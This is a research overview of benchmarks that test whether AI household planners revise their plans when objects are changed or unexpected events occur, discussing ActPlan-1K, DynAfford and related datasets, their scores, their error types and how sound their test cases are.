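# Robustness of household robot planners to changed objects and unexpected events

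## What a household planner does and how a changed situation alters the correct plan

An embodied planner turns a household instruction, such as "water the houseplants", into a sequence of actions for a robot or for a simulated agent in a virtual home. Since about 2022, researchers have built many such planners on large language models, which take in and generate text, and on vision-language models (VLMs), which also take in images. These models are trained on many accounts of how people cook, clean and tidy up, so they can often write a sensible plan for an unfamiliar home. But the usual plan can be wrong if a tap runs dry, a mug is dirty or a cupboard door swings shut. A robust planner still produces a correct plan after such a change.

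### What goes in and what comes out

A typical planner receives an instruction, some images and a list of allowed actions. *ActPlan-1K* (Su, Ling and colleagues, 2024) gave VLMs a written description of a household task, two to five pictures of the rooms, and eight main actions: walk to, grab, place inside, place on top, open, close, switch on and switch off. The model returns a list in which each line names an action and its object. Moving food from the refrigerator to the sink takes five lines. The first is `walk_to(refrigerator)`, and the rest tell the robot to open the refrigerator, grab the food, walk to the sink and place the food inside it.

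Some newer planners receive more information and return less of the plan at a time. The planner in *From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) receives the instruction, the current camera view, a map of the relations between objects, and a log of recent steps with their results. It returns a short passage of reasoning and a single action. The simulator carries out that action and reports success, degraded success or failure.

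A separate controller turns the planner's output into motion. The command `grab(cup)` doesn't specify where the gripper should close or how fast the arm should travel, so the controller translates each step into joint positions, velocities or torques over time, according to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The planner can therefore work more slowly than the controller, which has to keep the arm steady from moment to moment. In the system described in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLM keeps a running summary of what the robot has finished and what comes next, while a second model generates the continuous motion. Planning and control are different functions, but a single large model may do part of both, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

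The division between planner and controller matters for testing because a robot can drop a cup through a poor grip even when its plan is perfect. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) takes the controller's work out of the test by automatically placing the simulated agent within reach of whatever object the planner names, so that a failure reflects the plan and not the arm.

### Object states, preconditions and effects

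Whether an action works depends on object states, which are properties that can change, such as open, dirty, burnt or occupied. For example, the preconditions for putting a plate in a cabinet are that the robot is holding the plate and standing at the cabinet, and that the cabinet is open. The effects are that the plate is in the cabinet and the robot's hand is free. If the cabinet is closed, the plan must include opening it first.

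Simulators can store all this as statements that are either true or false. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, define a state as a set of objects together with a table of such statements about them, and an action as something that leads from one state to the next. For the plate, the record changes as follows:

| Statement | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
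| `open(cabinet)` | true | true |
| `holding(robot, plate)` | true | false |
| `inside(plate, cabinet)` | false | true |

Some of these statements depend on physical quantities. The household simulator *iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) tracks temperature, wetness and dirt as numbers and applies thresholds to them. Food counts as cooked if the highest temperature it has reached, T_max, satisfies T_cooked ≤ T_max < T_burnt, and as burnt if T_max ≥ T_burnt. A door counts as open once its joint has moved more than 5% of its range.

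Because "burnt" depends on the highest temperature a cookie has reached, a burnt cookie stays burnt after it cools. No later action can repair it, so the plan has to work around it. Scrubbing removes a stain, so a plan that involves a stained plate only needs an added washing step. The planner may also have to infer these states from images, such as from the cookie's changed appearance in the simulator, rather than receive a statement like `burnt(cookie)`.

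A sensible plan must respect more than physical preconditions. A robot can physically put a dirty cloth in a drawer, but a person who found the cloth dirty would wash it first. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a precondition that people leave unsaid. "Precondition" therefore covers both what makes an action possible and what makes it reasonable.

### One-shot and closed-loop planning

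In one-shot planning, the model writes the whole plan before the robot acts and never revises it. In closed-loop planning, the model revises the remaining plan after each step, based on the observed result. Tupini and colleagues' test uses a closed loop. At every turn, the model writes all the remaining steps, the simulator carries out only the first, and the model receives new images and a signal indicating only whether that step succeeded.

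One task is to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The initial plan is to take the mug to the coffee machine. When the mug comes into view, it is dirty, so the revised plan is to go to the sink, fetch a sponge and turn on the tap. The sink then turns out to be full, so the next plan is to set the mug down on the counter and remove a wine bottle and a potato from the sink before washing the mug.

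A one-shot planner given only the opening picture would have had no evidence of either problem. A fair one-shot test must therefore include every relevant fact in the input, while a closed-loop test can withhold facts until the robot can observe them.

### What counts as a changed case

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is correct for a given starting state, goal and set of constraints if the robot can carry out each action when its turn comes, the final state satisfies the goal, and nothing along the way or at the end violates a constraint. In the kitchen tasks of AsgardBench, the constraints include a closed refrigerator and a tap that is off. A single case often has many correct plans, since it seldom matters, for example, which of two clean plates goes into the cupboard first.

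A change to the situation tests robustness only if it makes a previously correct plan wrong. If the baskets in a packing task are blue instead of red, or the water is off while the robot dusts a shelf, a planner that ignores the difference still succeeds, so its success doesn't show whether it can adapt. A normal case is a task in its usual circumstances, where the familiar procedure is correct. A changed case is the same task with an altered object or an added event that makes that procedure wrong.

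A fair comparison must meet two further conditions. First, the changed task must still have a solution. After altering their tasks, Chen, Liang and colleagues used a symbolic planner, a program that searches for action sequences by rule, to write new demonstrations, and they kept only the tasks it could still solve in full. Second, the goal must stay the same, since a new goal makes a new task. This second condition can be ambiguous. If the task is to put a cookie in each gift basket and two of the cookies are burnt, the literal goal may be impossible to meet even though the robot can still achieve its purpose, a set of baskets fit to give away. Whoever writes the case has to decide whether the plan must serve the literal goal or the purpose.

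The gift baskets come from ActPlan-1K, where Su and colleagues sorted changes into three kinds:

- **An object's property:** burnt cookies are unfit as gifts, so two baskets go without.
- **An object's function:** the water supply is off, so bottled water from the countertop replaces the kitchen tap.
- **An event that adds steps:** food has burnt in the microwave, so the robot must take it out before cleaning.

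In these examples the correct plan leaves something out, substitutes one thing for another, or does something extra. The old plan also fails in different ways. With the dry tap, the robot can turn the handle but no water comes. With the burnt cookies, the robot can complete every step of the old plan and put a cookie in each basket. The result is wrong only because burnt food makes a bad present, so a simulator that checks actions one by one would not detect the failure. The kinds can overlap, since the robot also finds burnt cookies in the microwave.

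### How the change reaches the planner

The same fact can reach a planner in four ways, and each makes a different demand on it.

| How the change arrives | The burnt cookies, for example | What the planner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the instruction | The task description mentions two burnt cookies | Work out what the words imply for the plan |
| Visible at the start | The first picture shows two blackened cookies | Detect the state without a prompt to look for it |
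| Discovered during the task | The cookies are in a closed tin, which the robot opens halfway through | Revise a plan that rested on an assumption |
| Happens during the task | The cookies burn while the robot sets out the baskets | Discard information that used to be true |

Su and colleagues write the change into the task description and also load it into the simulator before taking the pictures, so the planner may receive it in both the text and the pictures. In DynAfford, the benchmark that accompanies *ADAPT*, the microwave may already be in use, the pan used or the cloth dirty when the task begins, but the instruction is the same as in the normal case. If the first camera view does not include the cloth, the robot discovers the dirt later, as it does with the mug and the full sink in AsgardBench.

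Yuan and colleagues change the world while the task is running. A cabinet closes before the robot returns to it, or an object moves after the robot has observed it. They also interfere with the outcomes of actions, so that the robot drifts off course or an object it has put in the right place does not stay there. The plan may no longer work even if the planner was right at every earlier step. Success with a stated change is weak evidence about the other three, because a planner that is told about burnt cookies does not have to detect them.

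### Two senses of "counterfactual"

The research literature often calls a changed case "counterfactual", meaning that a premise has been altered. Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023), in *PlaSma*, define "counterfactual replanning" as rewriting an existing plan for a goal so that it meets an added condition, such as having to see a movie at home. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, apply the word to any variation on a task's default conditions, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. They stress that the altered condition need not be outlandish and may even appear in a model's training text.

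In philosophy and the study of causation, a counterfactual more often concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Some tests of embodied models use the word in that sense. The scoring guide in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) rewards answers for predicting the outcome under a stated condition and for explaining the causal link, and penalizes answers that offer recovery advice instead.

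"If the tap had been off, what would have happened to the plants?" calls for a prediction, which is that they would have stayed dry. "The tap is off; water the plants" calls for a plan that uses the bottled water. Changed cases are of this second type, because the tap really is off in the world where the robot must act. Predicting that a dry tap yields no water gives the robot a reason to look elsewhere, but prediction and planning are still separate abilities, and a test of either one does not measure the other.

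### Why a language model might produce the usual plan anyway

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, which makes them favor likely continuations. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that this would persist even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and likelihood should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a result that supports the prediction. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence, but with 13% accuracy when it was an improbable string of words. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency across 11 tasks, in which models from 2023 did better than chance under altered conditions but consistently worse than under the default ones. For a household planner told to "water the houseplants", the likely continuation is to get water from the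 tap, even if the situation calls for a different plan.

People leave things out of their writing, which may add to the effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that when the task was to serve a meal, all the models they tested in 2024 set the goal as a chicken on the table rather than on a plate, presumably because that is how people talk. Text about housework likewise describes many steps but few of the checks that people make without mentioning them.

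Models newer than GPT-4 still show this pattern. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models correctly answered 84.9% of genuine riddles but only 50.7% of questions that were worded like riddles but contained no trick. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers altered the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, so that switching was wrong. Several models still recommended switching. Questions in *BrainBench* (2026) depend on unstated physical constraints, for example that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, even if the walk there is short. Average accuracy was 40%. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to models failing to apply relevant knowledge they have, which is also the most natural explanation for a planner that packs burnt cookies.

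There are reasons for caution. One of the nine models in the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its approach on the large majority of the trick-free questions, so the tendency is not a fixed property of language models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points to close human analogues for many of the failures that critics cite as proof that models do not reason. The riddles are also word puzzles, whereas a household planner may rely on pictures. A planner that walks to a dry tap may have followed a habit, misread the picture, or had no picture of the tap.

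## Writing changed cases and their correct plans

To write a changed case, someone has to think of a plausible mishap, build it into a scene and work out what a sensible person would do about it. ActPlan-1K is a useful example because Su and colleagues described each of these stages, and because few other planning benchmarks combine pictures with changed circumstances. *LLaPa* (2025) named it as the only known one.

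### From an ordinary chore to a changed one

Su and colleagues began with Behavior-100, a collection of 100 everyday chores such as watering houseplants and cleaning a freezer. Each chore has a definition that a simulator can read. According to the documentation of BEHAVIOR, the research project behind the chores, a definition lists the objects, the conditions that hold at the start and the conditions that must hold at the end. For example, `(ontop candle.n.01_1 table.n.02_1)` puts the first candle on the first table at the start.

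To make a normal case, the researchers loaded a chore's definition into the simulator iGibson 2.0, recorded a video tour of the virtual home and chose pictures that showed the relevant objects. ChatGPT turned the definition into a task description in plain language. Annotators then wrote the reference plan, mostly using the eight main actions, but they could add others, such as wiping or pouring, where common sense required them.

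To write the changed cases, the researchers asked ChatGPT how people usually carry out a chore and what might happen along the way. People kept the suggestions that were plausible and that the simulator could represent. They wrote each one into a new definition, loaded it, took new pictures and wrote a new reference plan.

This is a sensible division of labor, since a language model can list dozens of mishaps in seconds and people can throw out the silly ones. But the people only remove suggestions, so the test never includes a mishap that ChatGPT overlooks. VLMs could overlook the same mishaps when they plan, because both kinds of model learn from similar text. Testers could look for the missing mishaps by asking professional cleaners or reading the failure logs of real robots.

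### Why the cookies are burnt

One of ChatGPT's suggestions for the gift-basket task was that the cookies or the cheese might have gone bad. iGibson 2.0 has a state for burnt food but none for spoiled food, so Su and colleagues burnt two of the cookies instead.

The substitute keeps the main idea that some of the food is unfit to give away. However, a burnt cookie is visibly dark, whereas spoiled cheese may look normal, so the burnt version is probably easier to detect in a picture. The right response may also differ. Spoiled food belongs in the trash, but a burnt cookie can stay on the table, which is where the reference plan leaves it.

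Su and colleagues acknowledge that iGibson 2.0's short list of object states limited the changes they could define. ActPlan-1K therefore covers only mishaps that the simulator can depict. The researchers also acknowledge that the simulator's low-resolution pictures may have made objects harder for the models to recognize.

### The gift baskets in full

In BEHAVIOR's *Task 26*, a later version of the chore, four baskets are on the living room floor, and four candles, four cookies, four pieces of cheese and four bows are on the tables. The robot must put one of each item into every basket.

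The changed case adds two facts to the starting state. In simplified notation:

| Statement | Normal case | Changed case |
|---|---|---|
| `burnt(cookie_1)` | false | true |
| `burnt(cookie_2)` | false | true |
| `burnt(cookie_3)` | false | false |
| `burnt(cookie_4)` | false | false |

If the robot carries one item at a time, each item takes four steps: walk to the table, grab the item, walk to the basket and place the item inside. The two reference plans for the first basket then look like this:

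| Item | Normal case | Changed case |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | `walk_to(table)`, `grab(cookie_1)`, `walk_to(basket_1)`, `place_inside(basket_1, cookie_1)` | No steps |
| Cheese | `walk_to(table)`, `grab(cheese_1)`, `walk_to(basket_1)`, `place_inside(basket_1, cheese_1)` | The same four steps |
| Candle | `walk_to(table)`, `grab(candle_1)`, `walk_to(basket_1)`, `place_inside(basket_1, candle_1)` | The same four steps |
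| Bow | `walk_to(table)`, `grab(bow_1)`, `walk_to(basket_1)`, `place_inside(basket_1, bow_1)` | The same four steps |

The second basket also gets no cookie in the changed case. The third and fourth baskets get `cookie_3` and `cookie_4`, so their steps are the same in both plans. The normal plan moves 16 items in 64 steps, and the changed plan moves 14 items in 56 steps.

The example plan that Su and colleagues published uses only `grab(cookie)`, which is clear enough when all the cookies are alike. Once two of them are burnt, the plan needs to number the cookies, because two `grab(cookie)` steps don't show whether the planner chose the good ones. The basket numbers matter less. Any two baskets can be left without a cookie, so a fair judge also accepts a plan that puts the good cookies in the first and second baskets.

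A changed case may need a new goal as well as a new starting state. In the original definition, the task is complete when every basket contains one of each item, and a burnt cookie still counts as a cookie. If the writer changes only the starting state, an automatic check of the goal will accept the old plan and reject the correct plan, which leaves two baskets without cookies. A corrected goal would require that every unburnt cookie is in a basket, that no basket has more than one cookie and that no burnt cookie is in any basket. Su and colleagues did not need such a formula because people judged the plans, but automatic scoring requires one.

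### How many different changes there are

ActPlan-1K contains 100 normal activities and 53 changed ones. Su and colleagues loaded each activity into three randomly selected virtual homes and generated up to three arrangements of the objects in each home, so each activity has up to nine instances.

| Type | Activities | Instances | Mean length of reference plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 825 | 23.95 steps |
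| Changed | 53 | 362 | 31.93 steps |

The 362 changed instances repeat 53 ideas about seven times each. A planner that treats burnt cookies as a suitable gift can fail in every home where they appear, and all of these failures reflect the same gap. So 53 is a more meaningful number than 362 for judging how broadly a planner adapts.

About 45% of the changes concern what an object can be used for, 30% an object's properties, and 25% an event that calls for extra steps. Cleaning accounts for 42% of the changed activities, so being unusually good or bad at cleaning will have a large effect on a planner's average score.

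On average, the changed plans are a third longer than the normal ones. Su and colleagues attribute this to the extra steps that unusual situations require, although a change can also shorten a plan, as with the gift baskets. This difference complicates any comparison, because a longer plan offers more chances for error even when nothing unusual has happened.

### Scores in 2024

Su and colleagues tested four VLMs prominent at the time: two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Each model wrote its whole plan from the description and the pictures. Human judges marked a plan correct if it would achieve the entire goal, even if its steps were in a different order from the reference plan's.

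| Model | Correct on normal cases | Correct on changed cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.0% | 3.9% | 4.1 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.2% | 10.2% | 12.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0% | 22.8% | 9.2 points |
| GPT-4V | 29.1% | 9.4% | 19.7 points |

All four models did worse on the changed cases, but they also failed most of the normal ones. This makes the scores on the changed cases hard to interpret, because a model that can't pack ordinary gift baskets will probably fail for the same reasons when the cookies are burnt.

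The comparison between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V is more informative because they were only 2.9 points apart on normal cases, yet Gemini was correct more than twice as often on changed cases. A tester who ran only the normal cases would have thought the two models were nearly equal.

The judges also recorded whether every step was plausible, regardless of whether the plan reached its goal. Gemini fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%, while GPT-4V fell from 39.6% to 25.2%. Gemini's steps stayed about as plausible as before, even though fewer of its plans achieved the goal. This would be expected if Gemini sometimes writes a reasonable plan for the wrong situation, although longer plans that leave something out could also explain it.

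The judges probably did not score every instance, because no whole number of correct plans out of 362 gives 22.8%. All the percentages fit totals of 275 normal and 127 changed cases. On those totals, Gemini wrote 29 correct plans for changed cases and GPT-4V wrote 12. The gap between those two is large enough to take seriously, but the seven-plan difference between GPT-4V (9.4%) and Claude 3 Haiku (3.9%), for example, is modest.

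### Newer runs

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *GaLa*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ActPlan-1K on a wider range of models, including GPT-4o and several open-weight models. They also tested their own system, GaLa, which they trained on ActPlan-1K and which gives a VLM a structured description of how the objects in a room are grouped.

| Model | Correct on normal cases | Correct on changed cases | Difference |
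|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 21.4% | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.6% | 25.8% | 12.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 37.9% | 27.9% | 10.0 points |
| InternVL3 | 38.4% | 28.2% | 10.2 points |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.5% | 27.8% | 10.7 points |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 24.4% | 23.8% | 0.6 points |
| GaLa | 47.5% | 37.2% | 10.3 points |

Open models have improved a great deal since 2024, when Su and colleagues left such models out because they couldn't keep to the required format. One of them, VILA, wrote ordinary sentences and then repeated the same few steps until its output ended. In the newer comparison, small open models come within two points of GPT-4o on normal cases and beat it on changed ones.

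The difference in scores between normal and changed cases persists for nearly every model. DeepSeek-VL2 is the exception, but it is also the weakest of these models on normal cases. A small difference alone therefore does not show that a planner is robust, and the two scores need to appear side by side.

Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested in both, scores 6.6 points higher on normal cases in the newer one. Wang and colleagues also limited every model's output to 512 tokens (words or word fragments). If a step takes about ten tokens, the limit leaves room for about 50 steps, so the 56-step plan for the gift baskets would not fit. The limit probably hurts the changed cases more, since their plans are longer on average.

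The newer comparison shows that the gap persisted after GPT-4V, but even this comparison includes none of the leading general-purpose models of 2026, which may do much better.

### Six ways in which the plans went wrong

Su and colleagues examined a sample of 40 activity plans from the four models, covering both normal and changed cases, and sorted the errors into six types.

| Error type | Example |
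|---|---|
| Missing action | The robot takes food out of the refrigerator and places it in the sink without walking to the sink. |
| Mistaken property or function | The plan treats burnt cookies as suitable gifts, or uses vinegar instead of salt to melt ice. |
| Mistaken cause or effect | The robot cleans shoes with soap and a rag that are still dry. |
| Incorrect form | The model writes `(brush sweater1)` instead of naming the action first and putting the object in parentheses. |
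| Invented tool | The robot waters the houseplants with a watering can that is not in the scene. |
| Misread image | The plan puts away two plates when there are eight. |

Missing actions were the most common error, and mistakes about properties or functions were common in all four models. Packing a burnt cookie is a mistake of the second kind, and is close to what a changed case is meant to expose. A planner can leave out the walk to the sink whether or not the case has been changed, but that missing action still lowers its score on changed cases.

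Because the sample mixes normal and changed cases, it can't show which errors the changes caused. A tester can find out by counting each type of error separately in the two groups. If missing walks are equally frequent in both and mistakes about properties are much more frequent in changed cases, the extra failures come from the changes. Su and colleagues note that mistakes about properties and functions came mostly from the altered circumstances, which suggests that the changes caused extra failures.

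### Earlier tests that used only text

Two earlier projects altered household tasks without pictures. In *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022) changed tasks automatically in three ways. They took household tasks from RobotHow, a collection of step-by-step programs for a virtual home, and instructions on many other subjects from the website WikiHow.

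| What they altered | Original task | Altered task | Effect on the reference plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | Watch TV | Watch TV in bedroom | "Walk to bedroom" becomes the first step |
| Intermediate step | Work | Work (Find Computer) | None |
| Final goal | Turn light off | Turn light off and Clean | The plan for cleaning follows the plan for the light |

This method takes little work because the program that alters the task can also alter the reference plan. But few of the results are the kind of changed case that tests robustness. "Work (Find Computer)" has the same reference plan as "Work", which already included finding the computer, so the added words give the planner a hint. "Turn light off and Clean" has a new goal, so it tests whether a model can plan two chores in a row. Changing the location comes closer, although the program chose locations at random and only added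 a walk to the start of the plan.

Lu and colleagues asked people to rate plans for 50 tasks from each collection on a five-point scale. One rating was for coverage, meaning how fully a plan included the steps the task needed. They compared two existing prompting methods with their own, which added facts from a database of everyday knowledge, and tried each with three language models. On the WikiHow tasks, where they altered only the intermediate step, coverage ratings rose after the alteration for all nine combinations of method and model. With GPT-3 and their own method, for example, the rating rose from 3.72 to 3.85. Lu and colleagues attribute the increase to guidance from the added step.

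Results were mixed on the household tasks, where they used all three alterations. Coverage fell from 3.72 to 3.67 for their own method with GPT-3 but rose from 3.26 to 3.45 for one of the older methods. The alterations differed more clearly on an automatic measure, from 0 to 1, of how closely a plan's wording matched the reference plan. Plans from their method with GPT-2 scored 0.183 with an added step, 0.169 with a new location and 0.082 with two combined tasks. The combined tasks were the hardest, probably because their plans were the longest, so the low score is weak evidence about how well the method adapts to a change.

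Brahman and colleagues came closer to realistic changes with CoPlan, a large collection of goals, plans and conditions. They used GPT-3 to write a plan for a goal, then a condition that might affect it, and a revised plan. The conditions covered places, equipment, safety and the person's own needs, such as a closed store, missing tools, plates too heavy to carry or an injury. In one example, the goal was to empty a dryer's lint filter, and the condition was that the lint trap was too hot to touch. The original plan had the person grip the trap with bare fingers, while the revised plan kept almost every step but used a heat-resistant glove.

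Brahman and colleagues filtered out poor examples by hiring online workers to judge part of the material and training smaller models to imitate those judgments. The workers assessed whether each of 6,100 conditions made the goal more specific or harder to achieve without making it impossible. They also checked whether about 10,500 revised plans contained all the necessary steps and respected the condition. After filtering, CoPlan had 43,690 examples, each with a goal, a plan, a condition and a revised plan. People checked the test set examples directly.

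Brahman and colleagues then used CoPlan to train small language models, named PlaSma, to rewrite plans. Three workers judged each of 300 rewritten plans by majority vote. The best PlaSma model, with 11 billion parameters, produced a good plan 86.33% of the time. A version of GPT-3 with about 16 times as many parameters did so 90% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Missing steps were again the most common fault.

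Besides forgetting steps, models sometimes reacted to a problem without solving it. When asked to help someone who had trouble bending down to clear leftovers from the refrigerator, a model added a chair and used it to open the refrigerator door. When asked to buy a watch after the buyer's payment information had been compromised, a model had the buyer enter the same information and then verify it. The workers had a separate category for plans that handled a condition trivially, such as by adding the step "find money" for a person who has none.

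The 2023 scores near 90% may overstate how easily language models handled changed circumstances. The task gave the model the old plan, stated the new condition and asked for a revision, so the model did not have to detect that a change was needed. The model also answered in ordinary sentences, with no pictures to interpret and no fixed set of actions. In ActPlan-1K, the planner gets no old plan, so it has to detect that the familiar procedure no longer works, and it has to spell out every walk and grab. The ability to adapt is only one of many reasons the two sets of scores differ.

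### Checking that a changed case is sound

A changed case is sound if the old plan fails, the task stays solvable, little else changes, and people agree on the right response. ActPlan-1K meets some of these conditions better than others.

The simplest way to check that a changed case needs a new plan is to submit the normal reference plan as an answer to it. If the judges accept that plan, the case tests nothing new. "Work (Find Computer)" would fail this check. Some CoPlan conditions might fail it too, because the normal plan may still work when a condition only makes the goal more specific. ActPlan-1K's published examples, with the burnt cookies, the dry tap and the microwave, all pass.

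It also helps to try the new plan in the normal case. With four good cookies, the changed gift-basket plan is wrong because it leaves two baskets without a cookie, so a planner has to tell the two cases apart to pass both. In the houseplant example, however, bottled water works just as well when the tap is running, so a planner that always used bottled water would pass both cases without considering the tap. The writer could fix this by giving the robot a reason to save the bottled water, such as a note that the family needs it for drinking.

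Every ActPlan-1K case has a reference plan written by a person. This is good evidence that the task can still be done, but not proof, because Su and colleagues considered the plans too long and complex to evaluate directly in the simulator. An annotator could overlook a closed door or wrongly assume that the robot can reach a bottle. Chen, Liang and colleagues filtered DynAfford's tasks with a symbolic planner, which gives a stronger guarantee for the conditions it represents. A person still has to check other conditions, such as whether burnt food makes an acceptable present.

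ActPlan-1K is weaker on keeping everything else the same. Ideally, the two versions of a task would use the same home, object arrangement and camera positions, and their descriptions would differ only in the words that state the change. If bottled water appears on the countertop only when the tap is off, the bottle gives away the answer, so it should be in the normal version too. But Su and colleagues selected homes at random for each activity, so a normal task and its changed version may take place in different kitchens.

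The averages are also not matched, because the normal score covers 100 activities, the changed score covers 53, and the changed plans are eight steps longer on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 9.2-point difference could therefore come partly from different activities and homes and from longer plans. A better comparison would use only the activities that have both versions and count how often a planner succeeds on the normal version and fails on the changed one.

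The hardest condition to establish is that people agree on the right response. Su and colleagues trained three PhD students to write the reference plans and judge the models' answers. They report that the quality was good but give no rate of agreement. They also collected more than two reference plans for each instance, which helps when several orders of steps are acceptable, but less when people disagree about what the robot should achieve. If two cookies are burnt, for example, one person might leave two baskets without cookies, another might break the good cookies in half so that every basket gets some, and a third might leave cookies out of every basket so that the gifts match.

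High agreement among judges doesn't settle this, because they might have written quite different plans themselves. In the study by Brahman and colleagues, pairs of workers agreed 94% of the time when they judged rewritten plans, but they were assessing plans they had been given. Writers and judges can disagree even about ordinary tasks. In a separate test on household goals in the VirtualHome simulator, judges accepted only about two thirds of the plans people had written. A good precaution is to describe the changed situation to several people who have not seen the reference plan and ask what they would do. If their answers differ, the writer can accept all the reasonable ones, state the purpose more clearly or drop the case.

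Even a sound case in ActPlan-1K cannot test how a planner responds to an event that happens while the robot is carrying out its plan. Su and colleagues describe a quarter of the changes as events that interrupt the normal procedure, but these events are fixed before planning starts. In the microwave example, the burnt cookies are already inside when the scene loads, and the model writes its whole plan with that fact in the input. For a real interruption, the microwave would have to be empty when the robot made its plan and contain burnt cookies when the robot came back with the sponge.

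## Testing changes that the instruction does not mention

In ActPlan-1K, the task description mentions the burnt cookies. In a real home, people rarely warn a robot about such problems. Someone who asks it to put the cloth in the drawer assumes that it will notice if the cloth is filthy. The planner has to see the dirt and work out that the cloth shouldn't be put away as it is. A planner that handles every condition stated in its instructions can therefore still miss the same conditions when nobody mentions them.

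### What changes when nobody states the condition

Language models show this difference even without pictures. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 100 everyday choices, each in four versions. In one scenario, the right choice depends on the weight of a couch, which the basic version does not mention. A second version replaces the couch with a lamp, which reverses the right answer. A third adds to the basic version that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and a fourth adds instead that it has a light gray fabric cover.

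Stating the condition helped the models that tended to miss it. Compared with an irrelevant remark, it raised the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by no more than 7 for seven of the ten models. The models also made the opposite mistake, choosing the cautious action in 12% to 39% of trials where the condition no longer applied, compared with about 10% for people. A test that contained only dirty cloths would not detect a household planner that also washes clean ones.

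The irrelevant remark is a useful control because shortening an instruction can itself cause failures. In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed unnecessary words from 1,303 household instructions, such as "from the fridge" in "take the cup from the fridge". People checked that each shorter instruction was still clear and could be carried out. Across six agents, success fell by an average of 19.65% relative to the original instructions, although the simulated homes had not changed. If a tester deletes "the cloth is dirty" and the score drops, some of the drop may therefore come from the missing words. Replacing the sentence with "the cloth is blue" gives a fairer comparison.

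In some tests, the instruction leaves out the goal rather than the state of an object. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) paired direct requests, such as "Retrieve a drink", with indirect ones, such as "I'm thirsty", and found that models had difficulty with the indirect requests. This tests whether a planner can work out what a person wants, but not whether it notices that the only glass is dirty.

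### Occupied, used and dirty objects

DynAfford tests planners on object states that the instruction doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues built it from ALFRED, an older collection of household tasks in the simulator AI2-THOR. The tasks take place in 57 kitchens and bathrooms and involve picking up, placing, cleaning, heating, cooling and stacking objects. In about half of the episodes (single runs of a task), one or two objects are unavailable at the start, while in the rest everything is ready for use.

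The unavailable object may be an occupied microwave, a used pan or plate, or a dirty cloth. The robot can wash a dirty cloth to make it usable, but it only needs to wait for an occupied microwave. In an example from an earlier draft by Chen and colleagues, the occupied microwave becomes free after a while.

The test set has 1,081 instructions for rooms that also appear in the training data and 995 for new rooms. These cover far fewer distinct situations, because each demonstration comes with several differently worded instructions. The 867 changed cases in familiar rooms come from 182 demonstrations, and the 493 in new rooms come from 101.

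The cases are also unevenly split among the three kinds of unavailability. Tableware accounts for 605 of the 867 changed cases in familiar rooms and 316 of the 493 in new rooms. Dirty cloths, the leading example, account for 106 cases in familiar rooms and none in new rooms, so the scores in new rooms do not show how the agents handle a dirty cloth in an unfamiliar home.

### How a symbolic planner writes the new demonstration

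Fast-Forward, the symbolic planner that generates the new demonstrations, works from a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. Chen and colleagues added two statements to its vocabulary, one for whether an object can be cleaned and one for whether it is clean.

In a simplified version of the cloth and drawer example, the usual plan has six steps: go to the cloth, pick it up, go to the drawer, open it, put the cloth inside and close it. This plan no longer achieves the goal if the goal also requires the cloth to be clean.

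| Statement | At the start | After the usual plan | After the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inside(cloth, drawer)` | false | true | true |
| `isClean(cloth)` | false | false | true |

The planner therefore searches for an action that makes `isClean(cloth)` true. Washing does this, but the robot must be at the sink and holding the cloth. The planner inserts steps to go to the sink and wash the cloth after the step that picks it up, and the rest of the plan stays the same.

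The result can be wrong if the formula is flawed. Chen and colleagues' published example for stacking tasks makes cleanliness part of the goal, not a precondition for using the plate. The formula checks only the final state, so it does not rule out putting food on a dirty plate and washing the plate later. As printed, it also introduces the clean plate and the plate holding the food separately, without requiring them to be the same plate. In a kitchen with two plates, a clean spare could satisfy the cleanliness condition while the food sits on the dirty one. Naming the plate once and applying both conditions to it would prevent this.

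### Whether both halves have the same success criteria

Chen and colleagues state that goals, instructions and success criteria are identical in the normal and changed halves, so any difference in scores comes only from how well an agent reasons about unavailable objects. In their cloth example, earlier benchmarks require only that the cloth be in the drawer, while DynAfford also requires it to be clean. The example doesn't make clear which criteria the two halves share.

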